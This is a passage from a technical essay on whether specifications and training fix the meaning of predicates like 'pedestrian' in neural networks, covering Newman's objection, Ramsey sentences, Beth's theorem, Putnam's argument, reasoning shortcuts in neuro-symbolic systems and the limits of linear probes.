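Each concept has 16 possible extensions over four scenes, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 pairs. If the extension of `stop` isn't fixed, the rule excludes none of them, because for any pair we can let `stop` cover every scene that either concept covers. Fixing `stop` at {b, c, d} reduces the number to the 27 pairs counted earlier. This reduction therefore depends entirely on a fact about the car's brakes that the rule doesn't contain.

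Six of the 27 pairs are permuted copies of the intended pair. The other 21 have a different pattern. In one of them, for example, `red_light` covers b, c and d and `pedestrian` covers nothing. We can remove those 21 by adding axioms that require exactly one scene with both concepts, exactly one with only a pedestrian and exactly one with only a red light. Each concept must then hold in two of the scenes b, c and d, and the two concepts can't hold in the same two, which leaves 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. Any further axiom in this vocabulary that excludes one of these six also excludes the intended interpretation.

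Under the original rule, n scenes in which the car stops allow 3ⁿ pairs of extensions, which is more than 10⁴⁷⁷ for 1,000 scenes. A real network can't compute every one of these pairs, because it must produce both concepts from one set of weights, but that limit comes from the network, not the axioms.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman used this kind of reasoning against Bertrand Russell in 1928. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that we know the qualities of our own perceptions but only the structure of the physical world behind them. Demopoulos and Friedman reconstruct the dispute in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. According to Russell, we know only that some relation R holds among physical things and gives them a certain structure, W. Newman replied that "any collection of things can be organized so as to have the structure W",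 as long as it has the right number of members. We can take any example of W, pair its members with the things in the collection, and define a relation that holds among those things whenever the original relation holds among their counterparts. So under Russell's theory, we can know only how many things the physical world contains.

Russell agreed. In a letter of April 1928 he wrote that he was "somewhat ashamed at not having noticed the point for myself". He said he had never really meant that we know only structure. He had assumed that physical events could overlap with perceptions in space and time and that we can perceive this overlap, so one of the relations in his theory already had a meaning.

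Insisting on the right domain doesn't help. Demopoulos and Friedman emphasise that Newman's problem remains even after we exclude interpretations about numbers, say. The exchanged interpretation of the driving rule, for example, is about the same four street scenes as the intended one.

Newman also considered excluding relations that are only arbitrary lists of pairs. For example, a list might link one of four objects to each of the other three. If we label that object with a Latin letter and the others with Greek letters, the list matches the relation "has a label from a different alphabet", which isn't just a list. We can do the same for any list, so excluding lists rules out very little.

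### What a Ramsey sentence leaves open

The modern version of the objection uses a device that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1929. Replace each predicate whose meaning is in doubt with a variable, and put "there exists" in front. If `stop` keeps its meaning, the Ramsey sentence of the driving rule is

∃P ∃R ∀x ( stop(x) ↔ ( P(x) ∨ R(x) ) )

This is true whatever the car does. If it stops in b, c and d, let P and R both be {b, c, d}. If it never stops, let both be empty. The Ramsey sentence of the safety rule "whenever there is a pedestrian, the car stops" is also true whatever the car does, because P can be empty. A tool that accepts any grounding map that makes these rules true will therefore approve every car, including one that never stops. Newman and his successors were writing about physics, so applying their argument to verification is an inference, though a direct one.

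Some Ramsey sentences do exclude some behavior. Suppose we add that some scene has a pedestrian but no red light, and that some scene has a red light but no pedestrian. The new Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the car stops in at least two scenes. It excludes a car that never stops, but stopping in any two scenes satisfies it, whatever those scenes contain.

Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, proves the general result. He divides the world into observable and unobservable objects, and keeps only the predicates for observable things fixed. The Ramsey sentence of a theory is then true if and only if the theory has a model (an interpretation that makes all its axioms true) that meets two conditions:

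1. its observable part has the same structure as the actual observable world;
2. its unobservable part has as many members as the actual unobservable world.

The proof again pairs off the objects and carries the relations across. So apart from having to fit the observable facts, the theory's claims about unobservable things amount only to a claim about how many there are. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) correctly lists the idea that a Ramsey sentence states only a size as a common confusion. The fixed vocabulary also adds a condition, as in the example with two stops.

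Ketland also corrects a detail in Demopoulos and Friedman's claim that, given a domain of the right size, the Ramsey sentence follows if the theory is consistent and all its observational consequences are true. This isn't quite enough when the observable domain is infinite. Ketland's counterexample is a theory of arithmetic with an added truth predicate. Its purely arithmetical theorems are all true, but it proves that some number has a certain property while proving of each of 0, 1, 2 and so on that it lacks the property. The theory is consistent, but it has no model in which the only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on.

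Lutz (2017) argues in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* that how trivial structural knowledge is depends on how the claim is read. The claim that the actual relations have a given structure is far from trivial. Replacing every non-logical symbol with a variable leaves only the claim that some relations or other have that structure, which amounts to a claim about the size of the domain. For example, the statement that exactly one of our four scenes has both a pedestrian and a red light gives useful information about the real pedestrians and lights, and it could easily have been false. But it doesn't identify the scene, which is what matters for a car.

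### Padoa's test and Beth's theorem

Axioms can sometimes fix a predicate's extension once the extensions of the other predicates are given. Logicians have an exact test for this, called Padoa's method. As Hodges (2007) explains in *Tarski on Padoa's method*, you show that a theory doesn't define a notion R in terms of its other notions by producing two models of the theory that are identical except for the extension of R.

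Suppose we know that the extension of `stop` is {b, c, d} and the extension of `red_light` is {b, d}. The extension of `pedestrian` must include c, because the car stops there without a red light, and it must exclude a, because the car doesn't stop there. But b and d can each be in or out, since a car stopped at a red light provides no evidence about whether anyone is in the road. That leaves four possible extensions. Two of them, {c} and {c, d}, are enough to show by Padoa's method that the rule doesn't define `pedestrian`, even in terms of `stop` and `red_light` together. The rule does define `stop`, because once `pedestrian` and `red_light` have extensions, `stop` has only one possible extension.

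Evert Beth proved in 1953 that first-order axioms can fix a predicate only if they entail a definition of it. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (van Benthem, 2026) states the theorem for a first-order theory T whose vocabulary consists of L plus one more predicate, P.

- T implicitly defines P if any two models of T that have the same domain and the same extensions for everything in L also have the same extension for P.
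- T explicitly defines P if there is a formula φ(x), written only in the vocabulary L, such that T implies ∀x ( P(x) ↔ φ(x) ).

Beth's theorem is that implicit and explicit definability are equivalent. Padoa's method uses the easy direction, that if the axioms imply an explicit definition of P in terms of L, then any two of their models that agree on L also agree on P. The hard direction is that if models of the axioms that agree on L always agree on P, then the axioms imply such a definition.

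Van Benthem also describes a stronger version, in which some of the other predicates can vary. If `red_light` can vary, the rule doesn't fix `pedestrian` relative to `stop` alone, because exchanging b and c preserves `stop` but changes `pedestrian`.

An extra axiom can supply the missing definition. Suppose an engineer adds that no scene has both a pedestrian and a red light. The axioms now imply

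pedestrian(x) ↔ ( stop(x) ∧ ¬red_light(x) )

`stop` and `red_light` now fully determine `pedestrian`, but they give it the wrong extension. When the extension of `red_light` is {b, d}, that of `pedestrian` is {c}, which leaves out the person crossing in scene d. The new axiom is false under the intended interpretation, but we can't detect this from the axioms alone, because other interpretations satisfy them.

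If a specification can mention the pixel values of camera images, and we hold these values fixed, the permutation argument loses much of its force. Pixel values identify each image, so a permutation that preserves them all leaves every image where it is. An axiom could then pick out the image of scene c by its pixels and put it in the extension of `pedestrian`, but such an axiom is just a label for one image. By Beth's theorem, first-order axioms that fixed `pedestrian` for all images relative to the pixel values would imply a formula that defines pedestrians in terms of pixels, and nobody can write that formula by hand. Applying the theorem to cameras is again an inference.

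However, someone can train an explicit definition of `stop_sign` in terms of pixels. The specification network in the NESAL approach is such a definition when written out as equations. Because it is explicit, it fixes the predicate, as Beth's theorem would lead us to expect. It is still doubtful whether the definition is correct.

*Beth definability* notes that the theorem fails if we consider only finite models, which matters for datasets. All the finite models of a theory can agree on a predicate even if no formula defines it. Padoa's method works in finite domains too, so the results for the four scenes stand.

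### Cats, dogs and "just more theory"

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, applied the argument to language as a whole. He imagined an ideal scientific theory that agrees with every observation people could make. He kept the meanings of observational words such as "red" and "touches" fixed for everything people can observe, and asked what determines what the other words refer to. He argued that, if the theory is consistent, some interpretation agrees with all the observations and makes every sentence of the theory true.

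The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* sets out the steps for an infinite world. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a consistent first-order theory has a model. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a theory with an infinite model has models of every infinite size, including the size of the world. The members of a model that size can be paired one-to-one with the things in the world. If each predicate is then reinterpreted to apply to the things paired with its extension in the model, the theory is true of the world. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, observes that the theorems hardly matter, because a consistent theory has a model and a large enough world contains the materials for a copy of it that makes the same sentences true. He credits Newman with anticipating the argument.

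In one of Putnam's examples, "cat" refers to dogs, "dog" refers to cats, and every other predicate is adjusted so that all of science remains true. Button (2013) points out in *The Limits of Realism* that Putnam thought it absurd to conclude that words have no definite reference, though people often attribute that conclusion to him. According to Button, Putnam used the absurd conclusion to argue against a certain kind of realism, which holds that truth is correspondence with a mind-independent world and that even an ideal theory might be false.

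Putnam rejected the natural reply that "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not dogs, cause people to use the word. He said that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory", because "causes" is one more predicate, and a permutation changes its extension along with the rest. He argued that "causes" can't attach "cat" to cats unless something has already attached "causes" to one definite relation. He made the same argument about statements of what would have happened in other circumstances.

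Lewis thought this misunderstood what a constraint is. If reference depends on causation, an interpretation has to conform to the actual causal facts, not just make the sentences of the causal theory true.

The difference shows up in the four scenes. Suppose an observer at the roadside keeps a log of the scenes in which someone is in the road, and an engineer adds a new predicate and an axiom:

∀x ( pedestrian(x) ↔ logged(x) )

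As a formula, this rules out none of the 27 pairs. The predicate `logged` has no extension until an interpretation gives it one, and in each pair it can be given the same extension as `pedestrian`. Putnam's argument therefore holds for anything the engineer can type into the specification. But if the engineer reads the log and finds scenes c and d in it, the extension of `logged` is {c, d}, and only four of the 27 pairs remain. All four give `pedestrian` its intended extension and differ only in whether there is a red light in c and d, where the pedestrian already accounts for the stop.

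A sceptic can ask what makes the marks in the log refer to people. Lewis admits that the sceptic will win this argument, since any answer uses words whose reference the sceptic can question in turn, but he points out that the answer may still be true. This seems the right attitude for engineering, because whether the log records the people in the road doesn't depend on who wins the argument.

### Are some extensions better than others?

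Lewis relied less on causation than on the idea, suggested by G. H. Merrill, that some classes are better candidates for reference than others because they reflect real similarities in nature. The fundamental properties of physics, such as mass and charge, rank highest. Cats and pencils rank lower because defining them in terms of physics takes a long chain of definitions, but they still rank far above a miscellaneous class like Lewis's coffee, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. On this view, the correct interpretations strike the best balance between choosing high-ranking classes and making our theory true. Lewis expected this balance to be somewhat vague, and so expected moderate indeterminacy.

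Rudolf Carnap had met the same problem in his *Aufbau* of 1928. He saw that a one-to-one transformation of the basic elements would produce other relations with the same structure, so he proposed to admit only relations that were in some sense natural, and to treat naturalness as a basic concept of logic. Newman considered a similar appeal to "important" relations and called it absurd, and Demopoulos and Friedman side with him against Carnap. Lewis's version is easier to defend because he doesn't count naturalness as logic and holds that physics discovers which properties are natural. One can still ask why reference should follow this ranking of properties, since a different ranking would favour different interpretations.

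Even if Lewis is right, his proposal doesn't settle the driving example. It excludes many strange extensions, such as one in which `pedestrian` covers people on weekdays and red lights at weekends. But the exchange of pedestrians and red lights uses the same two classes as the intended interpretation and only switches their names. Whatever the two classes score for naturalness, the total is the same. The rule is also equally true both ways, because ∨ doesn't care about order. To break the tie, one needs a further fact that treats pedestrians and lights differently and whose own predicates already have extensions, such as the observer's log. (Whether features inside a network can be more or less natural is a separate matter.)

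### Whose language is it?

van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thinks that no theory of natural classes is needed. Putnam's argument shows that certain functions from words to things exist. It doesn't follow that anyone can pick one out. Van Fraassen compares this to putting coordinates on a perfect sphere. There are plenty of functions that assign coordinates to its points, but nobody can choose a point to be the north pole, because nothing distinguishes any point from the others. On the Earth it is easy, because we can identify places independently.

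He then poses a dilemma for anyone who applies Putnam's argument to their own language. If we can't describe the things in the world, we can't specify an interpretation either. If we can describe them, we can also tell a right interpretation from a wrong one. For example, an interpretation of our word "cat" is wrong unless it assigns the word the set of cats. This relies on our own understanding of "cat", but Putnam's argument also relies on our understanding of its words.

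This answer works only for a language we already speak. Van Fraassen contrasts our position with that of anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language. Even if they know which of finitely many observed things the speakers call "water", anything else could still be inside or outside the word's extension, so for them Putnam's conclusion is true and unsurprising.

Van Fraassen doesn't discuss neural networks, but if we apply his distinction to them, a safety engineer is in both positions. The engineer speaks the language of the specification. If someone proposes that `pedestrian` refers to red lights, the engineer can say that the word doesn't mean that, and no theorem of logic invalidates that answer. But the engineer doesn't speak the language of the network, if it has one. The network's activations are more like the anthropologists' recordings, and a set of labelled images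 is like their finite list of things called "water". Knowing what "pedestrian" means doesn't reveal which activations, if any, stand for pedestrians.

Some psychologists in Putnam's time thought of the brain as a computer with an inner language, "mentalese", whose predicates describe the outside world. Putnam objected that a program refers only to what is inside the computer, and asked "how do extensions ever come into the picture at all?" For a network in a car, part of the answer is that the car has brakes and a camera, so people can check what some of the specification's predicates describe without interpreting the network. The brake record gives `stop` an extension and reduces 256 candidates to 27. Axioms that relate `pedestrian` to other uninterpreted predicates can't do this, however many there are.

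## Does training a network to obey the rules make it use the predicates as named?

Axioms leave `pedestrian` and `red_light` interchangeable. Training a network on thousands of real street scenes, and requiring it to derive every driving decision from the rule, does not in general force it to learn what pedestrians are. Researchers have worked out fairly exactly when it does.

### A rule inside the training loop

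A neuro-symbolic predictor has two stages. A neural network called the concept extractor turns an image into a probability for each concept. An inference layer then applies the rules to these probabilities and outputs a label such as `stop`. Developers usually train the whole system only on correct output labels, because annotating every concept in every image is expensive. The concepts named in the rules therefore have no training labels of their own.

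DeepProbLog, one of the best-known systems of this kind, computes the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that yield it. For the earlier image, the extractor outputs 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the probability that at least one is present is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.92, so the system outputs `stop` with probability 0.92. Suppose the image actually shows a person crossing on a green light. The extractor is wrong about both concepts, but the correct label is `stop`, so the training loss is small. The loss would be the same if the extractor output 0.2 for the red light and 0.9 for the pedestrian.

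Further training is likely to make this error worse. A small increase in the red-light probability raises the probability of `stop` by 0.8 times as much, while the same increase in the pedestrian probability raises it by only 0.1 times as much. The training step therefore pushes hardest on the red-light probability, which is already too high.

Other systems use the rules differently. The Semantic Loss penalises a network for outputs that contradict the rules, Logic Tensor Networks score the outputs with fuzzy logic, and Abductive Learning works backwards from the correct label to a concept combination that would explain it. Marconato and colleagues show that all these systems have the same reasoning shortcuts if the extractor predicts concepts with certainty.

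A network that learns mainly from rules, with few labels, can satisfy them even more easily. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy "if P then Q" by always outputting "not P", without learning Q. In the driving example, this is the case where `pedestrian` has an empty extension.

### Counting the remappings

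The theory in Marconato and colleagues assumes that the correct label depends on the image only through the true concepts, that each image has one definite set of true concepts, and that each set of concepts yields one label. The child hidden behind the parked van breaks the second assumption. The basic results also assume unlimited data and a network that can compute any function, so a network's failures in this setting can't be explained by too little data or too little capacity.

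Under these conditions, a predictor is optimal exactly when its labels match the correct ones on practically every image. If the rule gives the same label for two different concept combinations, more than one extractor achieves this, so the extractor is not identifiable from the data.

To count the alternatives, one groups together all images with the same true concepts, g, and asks what the extractor outputs for them on average. The answer is the network's concept remapping, α(g). A remapping is deterministic if every g leads to a single combination of concepts with certainty. Let β be the function that applies the rule to a combination of concepts and returns the label. Then

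number of deterministic shortcuts = (number of maps α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

The 1 is the intended mapping, which leaves every combination unchanged. If the data contain every combination and the extractor is unrestricted, each label that M combinations yield multiplies the first number by Mᴹ. In the driving example, three combinations yield `stop` and one yields `go`, so there are 3³ × 1¹ = 27 maps. These are the 27 interpretations counted earlier, and 26 of them are shortcuts.

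The ambiguity remains even with a complete dataset, and missing scenes add to it. If the training data contain no scene like c, with a pedestrian and a green light, the number of maps rises from 27 to 36, because the network can then output any of the four combinations there. A held-out test set with only the same kinds of scenes and labels doesn't help either, because all 27 maps give perfect driving decisions on it.

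Extractors output probabilities, so a network can also blend several shortcuts in infinitely many ways. This doesn't add a separate problem for most of the systems above. Marconato and colleagues report a theorem that if no deterministic shortcuts remain, every optimal predictor recovers the true concepts. The theorem assumes that mixing two concept combinations with different labels always leaves the system less confident in any label than the more confident combination would on its own. DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss meet this condition.

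### From 27 to 2 to 1

Most of the 27 maps are rather contrived. In one, `red_light` is true in scenes b, c and d while `pedestrian` is never true, so `red_light` has to depend on both the light and the people in the road. Suppose we instead require each predicate to depend on exactly one underlying fact, either whether someone is in the road or whether the light is red.

Both predicates must be false in scene a, the empty road with a green light, so each must copy its fact rather than negate it. They can't both copy the same fact. If both copied the state of the light, neither would be true in scene c and the car would drive at the pedestrian, which contradicts the label. The predicates must therefore copy different facts, which leaves only the intended mapping and the swap.

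A single labelled image of scene c is then enough to rule out the swap, because the label marks `pedestrian` as true and `red_light` as false, and the swap gives the opposite. A labelled image of scene d would not rule it out, because both predicates are true there under both mappings. Without the restriction, the label on scene c would still leave nine maps, since the network could output any of three combinations in each of b and d.

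The restriction removes 25 of the 26 shortcuts, so it matters much more than the label, but it is hard to impose. It concerns facts about the scene, while the network receives pixels in which people and lights appear together. An engineer could cut the image into regions and pass each through its own network. Marconato and colleagues note that this requires either ground-truth boxes around the objects, which are seldom available, or the output of an existing detector. A detector that can find pedestrians already contains a grounding map for `pedestrian`.

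### How wrong can the concepts be?

The number of wrong mappings does not limit the size of the error. Marconato and colleagues present a result by Yang and colleagues (2024) that uses knowledge complexity, the average number of concept combinations that the correct label rules out. If the four scenes are equally common, `stop` rules out one combination in three scenes and `go` rules out three in the fourth, so the average is 1.5. The maximum is 3, which a rule reaches only if each label leaves a single combination. Whenever the complexity is below the maximum, some extractor predicts every label correctly but has an infinite concept loss.

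An infinite loss is less serious than it sounds, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor gives to the true combination, which makes it infinite whenever the extractor is certain of a wrong one. The theorem also establishes only that such an extractor exists, not that training will find it.

Wang and colleagues (2023) give a more encouraging result for inputs made of k separate parts, such as k images of digits, when the same classifier handles every part. The result requires that repeating one concept value k times gives a different label for each value. Addition of two digits meets this condition, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 are all different. The concept error then shrinks as the label error does, though possibly only as fast as the k-th root of the label error. With two digits, one wrong sum in 10,000 could still mean roughly one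 wrong digit in 100. The result doesn't cover street scenes, because they don't come in such parts.

### Digits

Digit arithmetic is the standard test because the true concepts are easy to check. The network learns to output the sum of two handwritten digits without labels for the individual digits.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* reports an experiment with DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks on this task and on a simpler one, the parity of three bits. The training data contained every combination of concepts. For each system, the researchers trained models until 30 had fitted the labels almost perfectly, then checked which concepts those models had learned. On parity, all 30 models of every system had learned a shortcut. On addition, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the Semantic Loss models and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks models had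 learned one. When the researchers made the extractors process each concept separately, none of the models learned a shortcut on either task.

Even with bits, processing each input separately doesn't always make a network use the predicates as named. A network that applies the same function to every bit can still read each 0 as 1 and each 1 as 0. Training on the parity of two bits wouldn't rule out this swap, because flipping both bits leaves their parity unchanged. The experiment used three bits, and flipping all three changes their parity.

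It also fails when the training data are incomplete. Suppose the data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A separated extractor can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut, because 5 + 5 = 10 determines the reading of 5 and the other sums then determine the readings of 4, 3 and 2.

A larger experiment in the 2023 paper used only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. With only these pairs, a network can exchange even digits for odd ones and still get every sum right (for instance, 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 are both 12). All the extractors were separated. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are 100 when every answer is right.

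| System | Sums, no remedy | Digits, no remedy | Digits, with concept labels | Digits, with concept labels and an entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 88.0 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 21.5 | 41.5 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 98.6 |

A network that guessed digits at random would score around 10, so a score near zero means the networks were systematically wrong. The entropy term rewards the extractor for using all the concept values about equally often. Neither remedy alone helped DeepProbLog or the Semantic Loss much, and the best combination depended on the system.

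Misread digits cause errors when someone reuses them under another rule. The extractor that reads 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets their sum right, but it would give their product as 4 instead of 6. Marconato and colleagues describe a similar case in reinforcement learning, where an agent has to reach a pickaxe and a gem before a door. Nothing in the task distinguishes the pickaxe from the gem, so the agent may swap the two symbols, which does no harm until it uses them in a different task. The ambulance that ignores red lights has the same structure, but it is an illustration rather than an experiment.

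### Driving scenes

BDD-OIA is a dataset of frames from real driving, with 21 binary concepts per scene and four possible actions: move forward, stop, turn left and turn right. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* tests DeepProbLog on it because DeepProbLog guarantees that its outputs obey the rules. The F1 scores are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
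| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels and entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action labels and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Action labels, concept labels and entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only, with the rules applied afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |

None of these networks is close to optimal, so the concept errors include ordinary mistakes as well as shortcuts. The last row helps to separate the two kinds of error. A network that learns the concepts directly scores only 60.3 on them, which suggests that the images or annotations are difficult. The network that learns from actions alone scores about 21 points lower on the concepts but chooses better actions, so anyone who selected between these networks by their driving decisions would pick the one with worse concepts.

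The errors also follow the pattern the theory predicts. For some actions, the network trained on actions alone output the same combination of concepts for every scene. Training on concept labels too mostly corrected this, except for left turns. Annotators had marked the relevant concepts as absent in many scenes where the car could turn left, and the network learned their mistake.

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) use a solver to search for shortcuts, which they treat as assignments of names to the network's outputs that satisfy the rules but differ from the intended assignment. On BDD-OIA, the solver reached its limit of 10,000 alternative assignments in about half a second. The researchers then fixed the name of one output at a time until no alternative was left, which took 21 steps. BDD-OIA has 21 outputs,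 so the rules did not reduce the number they had to name by hand.

That comparison is somewhat biased against the rules, because the solver used only a handful of synthetic scenes and a full dataset could exclude more assignments. The procedure also isn't designed to minimize the number of steps. But on SDD-OIA, another driving task with 21 outputs, the same procedure hadn't removed all the alternatives after 100 rounds.

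Takemura and colleagues also prove that checking whether the rules allow only the intended assignment is coNP-complete. An alternative is easy to verify once found, but no known method quickly rules out all alternatives in every case. Checking only swaps of two names can miss some. Suppose three outputs must take the values 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. The intended assignment is (0, 1, 2). Swapping any two values breaks a constraint, but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) satisfy them all. Labelling one output is enough to decide between the three assignments.

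### What the remedies cost

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. In the worst case, an unrestricted extractor needs labels for every combination of concepts, since it can fit the labelled combinations and do anything on the rest. With 21 binary concepts there are 2²¹ combinations, about two million, before the rules exclude any. A variant that needs fewer labels is to label a few typical examples of each concept and classify new images by their distance from these prototypes. Marconato and colleagues report that this can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling if images of different concepts form separate clusters in the network's activations. They list four strategies as tested on BDD-OIA, including these two, and none removed all the shortcuts.

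Extra tasks work by adding rules that the same concepts must satisfy. In the 2023 experiments, networks that learned only to add a few pairs of digits had digit scores of about zero, and networks that learned only to multiply them scored between 38 and 78. Networks that learned both scored between 98 and 100. This requires a second set of labels, and the second task must be chosen carefully. A sum and a product determine two numbers but not their order, so a network that learns both for the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2 could still exchange 4 with 5, or 3 with 2. Marconato and colleagues write that learning both for these pairs leaves only the intended reading, which isn't quite right. Adding a third pair, 4 and 3, would rule out the exchanges.

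An engineer can also change the rules. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a rule that a red light and a green light never occur together. If the network then labels the pedestrian in scene c as a red light, this contradicts the green light in the same image. But this works only if `green_light` is correct in that scene. The original rule doesn't restrict `green_light` when the car stops, so an unrestricted network can avoid the contradiction by not reporting the green light. Some rules also can't be changed, such as the rules of arithmetic when a network is learning to recognise digits.

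Reconstruction requires the network to rebuild the image from its concepts and some extra variables for style. Two scenes with different true concepts must then have different outputs. Of the 27 driving maps, this leaves the six that give b, c and d three different combinations, the same six that the additional axioms left earlier. The swap is among them, since a decoder can rebuild a pedestrian from an output called `red_light`. Reconstruction needs this decoder as a second network, and for street scenes it may need object boxes as well. Contrastive learning trains the extractor to give the same concepts for slightly altered copies of an image and different ones for other images. It requires less than reconstruction and has much the same effect, but without a guarantee.

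Architectural separation needs no annotations when the input is already divided into parts. It was the most effective remedy on complete digit data, but it is the hardest to apply to camera images.

### Ensembles that disagree

When some shortcuts remain, a system can at least show which concepts they affect. A method called bears trains several extractors, usually five to ten, to find different concepts that all yield the right labels, then averages their outputs.

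Suppose one extractor has learned the intended mapping and another has learned the swap. In scene c, the first outputs 1 for `pedestrian` and 0 for `red_light`, and the second does the reverse, so the average for each concept is 0.5. In scene d, both extractors output 1 for both concepts, so each average is 1. The uncertainty appears in scenes b and c, where a label would also distinguish the two mappings. Marconato and colleagues report that asking people to label the most uncertain concepts works better with bears than with an ordinary predictor, which is often confident even about badly grounded concepts.

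A single standard extractor can't represent this uncertainty because it treats the concepts as independent. If `pedestrian` and `red_light` each have probability 0.5 in scene c, independence implies a probability of 0.25 that neither is present, so the probability of `stop` falls to 0.75, even though both members of the ensemble assign it a probability of 1. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids the problem with a diffusion model, which fills in the concepts step by step so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. According to Marconato and colleagues, NeSyDM's confidence fits its accuracy at least as well as that of bears, and it needs only one model.

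Neither method can identify which candidate mapping is intended. An ensemble can also miss a shortcut if all its members learn it, and its average will then be confident and wrong.

### When the network also learns the rules

In a concept bottleneck model, the network predicts concepts and a simple layer, usually linear, predicts the label from them. Training also sets that layer's weights, so the model learns the rule instead of being given it. This allows joint reasoning shortcuts, in which the model predicts the right labels even though its concepts, its learned rule or both are wrong.

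Suppose a model has to output 1 if the sum of two digits is odd and 0 if it is even. The training data contain pairs of even digits, pairs of odd digits, and odd digits followed by even ones. The model can map every even digit to 0 and every odd digit to 1, and learn to subtract the second value from the first. This gives the right answer on every training example. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it outputs −1, which isn't a possible answer.

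Some joint shortcuts are harmless. If a model swaps two concepts and also swaps their weights in the final layer, an engineer can compare its outputs with a few labelled images and rename the concepts. This fails if the model has merged two concepts, because renaming cannot separate them. Marconato and colleagues report that a model trained with concept labels can predict the concepts accurately and still learn the wrong rule. For verification, this is better than learning the wrong concepts, because a verifier with correct predicates can test the learned rule against the specification.

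Foundation models, which learn from huge datasets before anyone adapts them to a task, may ground some concepts well. Marconato and colleagues expect that training them to match images with captions works partly like giving them concept labels and partly like giving them many extra tasks. They also cite 2025 research in which vision-language models failed to recognise some basic visual concepts, although newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. In another 2025 study, Stein and colleagues asked language models to name the concepts in a task and write a program that used them. Some of the programs gave accurate answers from concepts that didn't match their names.

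These programs resemble reasoning shortcuts, but the theory of those shortcuts doesn't yet cover them. It describes an extractor that passes a fixed list of named concepts to a separate set of rules, and a foundation model has no such list inside it.

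## Does a probe that predicts a concept show which predicate the network represents?

A network with no named concept outputs may still encode concepts in its activations. Researchers usually look for them with a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations of one layer and predicts whether a concept is present. A probe that detects pedestrians with 99% accuracy does not by itself show that the network represents `pedestrian` or that the probe has found the predicate's extension.

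### From a direction to an extension

The probes that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train on language models are typical. They run labelled examples through a frozen network, record the activation vector h at one layer and subtract the average vector μ. The probe has one weight per activation, and these weights form a vector w. Its output is

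p = σ(w·(h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until p is close to 1 for positive examples and close to 0 for negative ones.

The vector w is a direction in activation space, and it needs a cut-off to define an extension. With a cut-off of 0.5, the predicate is true of every input whose score w·(h − μ) is above 0, meaning its activations lie on one side of a hyperplane. With a cut-off of 0.9, the score has to exceed about 2.2, so the extension shrinks.

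Many probing papers never choose a cut-off. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the AUROC, so a high AUROC doesn't determine a cut-off and is compatible with many extensions. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe trained on plain text keeps its direction when the same kind of statement appears in a chat format, but the scores shift, so a cut-off chosen on plain text would be in the wrong place for chat.

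### Same test scores, different pedestrians

Suppose a layer has only two activations, each averaging zero. The first, h₁, responds to human shapes, and the second, h₂, responds to the stripes of a crossing. In the labelled images, people appear only at crossings and every crossing has someone on it, so h₁ and h₂ are always equal. Here are the scores from three probes.

| Image | (h₁, h₂) | A: 3h₁ + h₂ | B: h₁ + 3h₂ | C: 2h₁ + 2h₂ |
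|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on a crossing, near | (2, 2) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Person on a crossing, far away | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Open road, some clutter | (−1, −1) | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Open road, clear | (−2, −2) | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Person on the road, no crossing | (2, −1) | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| Empty crossing | (−1, 2) | −1 | 5 | 2 |

The first four rows are typical images. All three probes are 100% accurate on them and give identical scores, so a larger test set of the same kind couldn't distinguish the probes. The last two rows are unusual images, and at a cut-off of zero the probes give `pedestrian` three different extensions. Only probe A classifies both images correctly. Probe B misses the person on the road.

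Training would still return a single probe. Weight decay, a common setting, penalises large weights, so it would select C, which has the smallest weights of all the probes that produce these scores. But C wrongly counts the empty crossing as a pedestrian.

The answer also depends on how h₁ and h₂ are scaled. Suppose the network multiplied h₂ by 10 and the next layer divided it by 10. Every output of the network would stay the same, but the probe with the smallest weights would now compute roughly 0.04h₁ + 3.96h₂ in the original units. Its score for the person on the road would be −3.9, so the extension of `pedestrian` would have changed.

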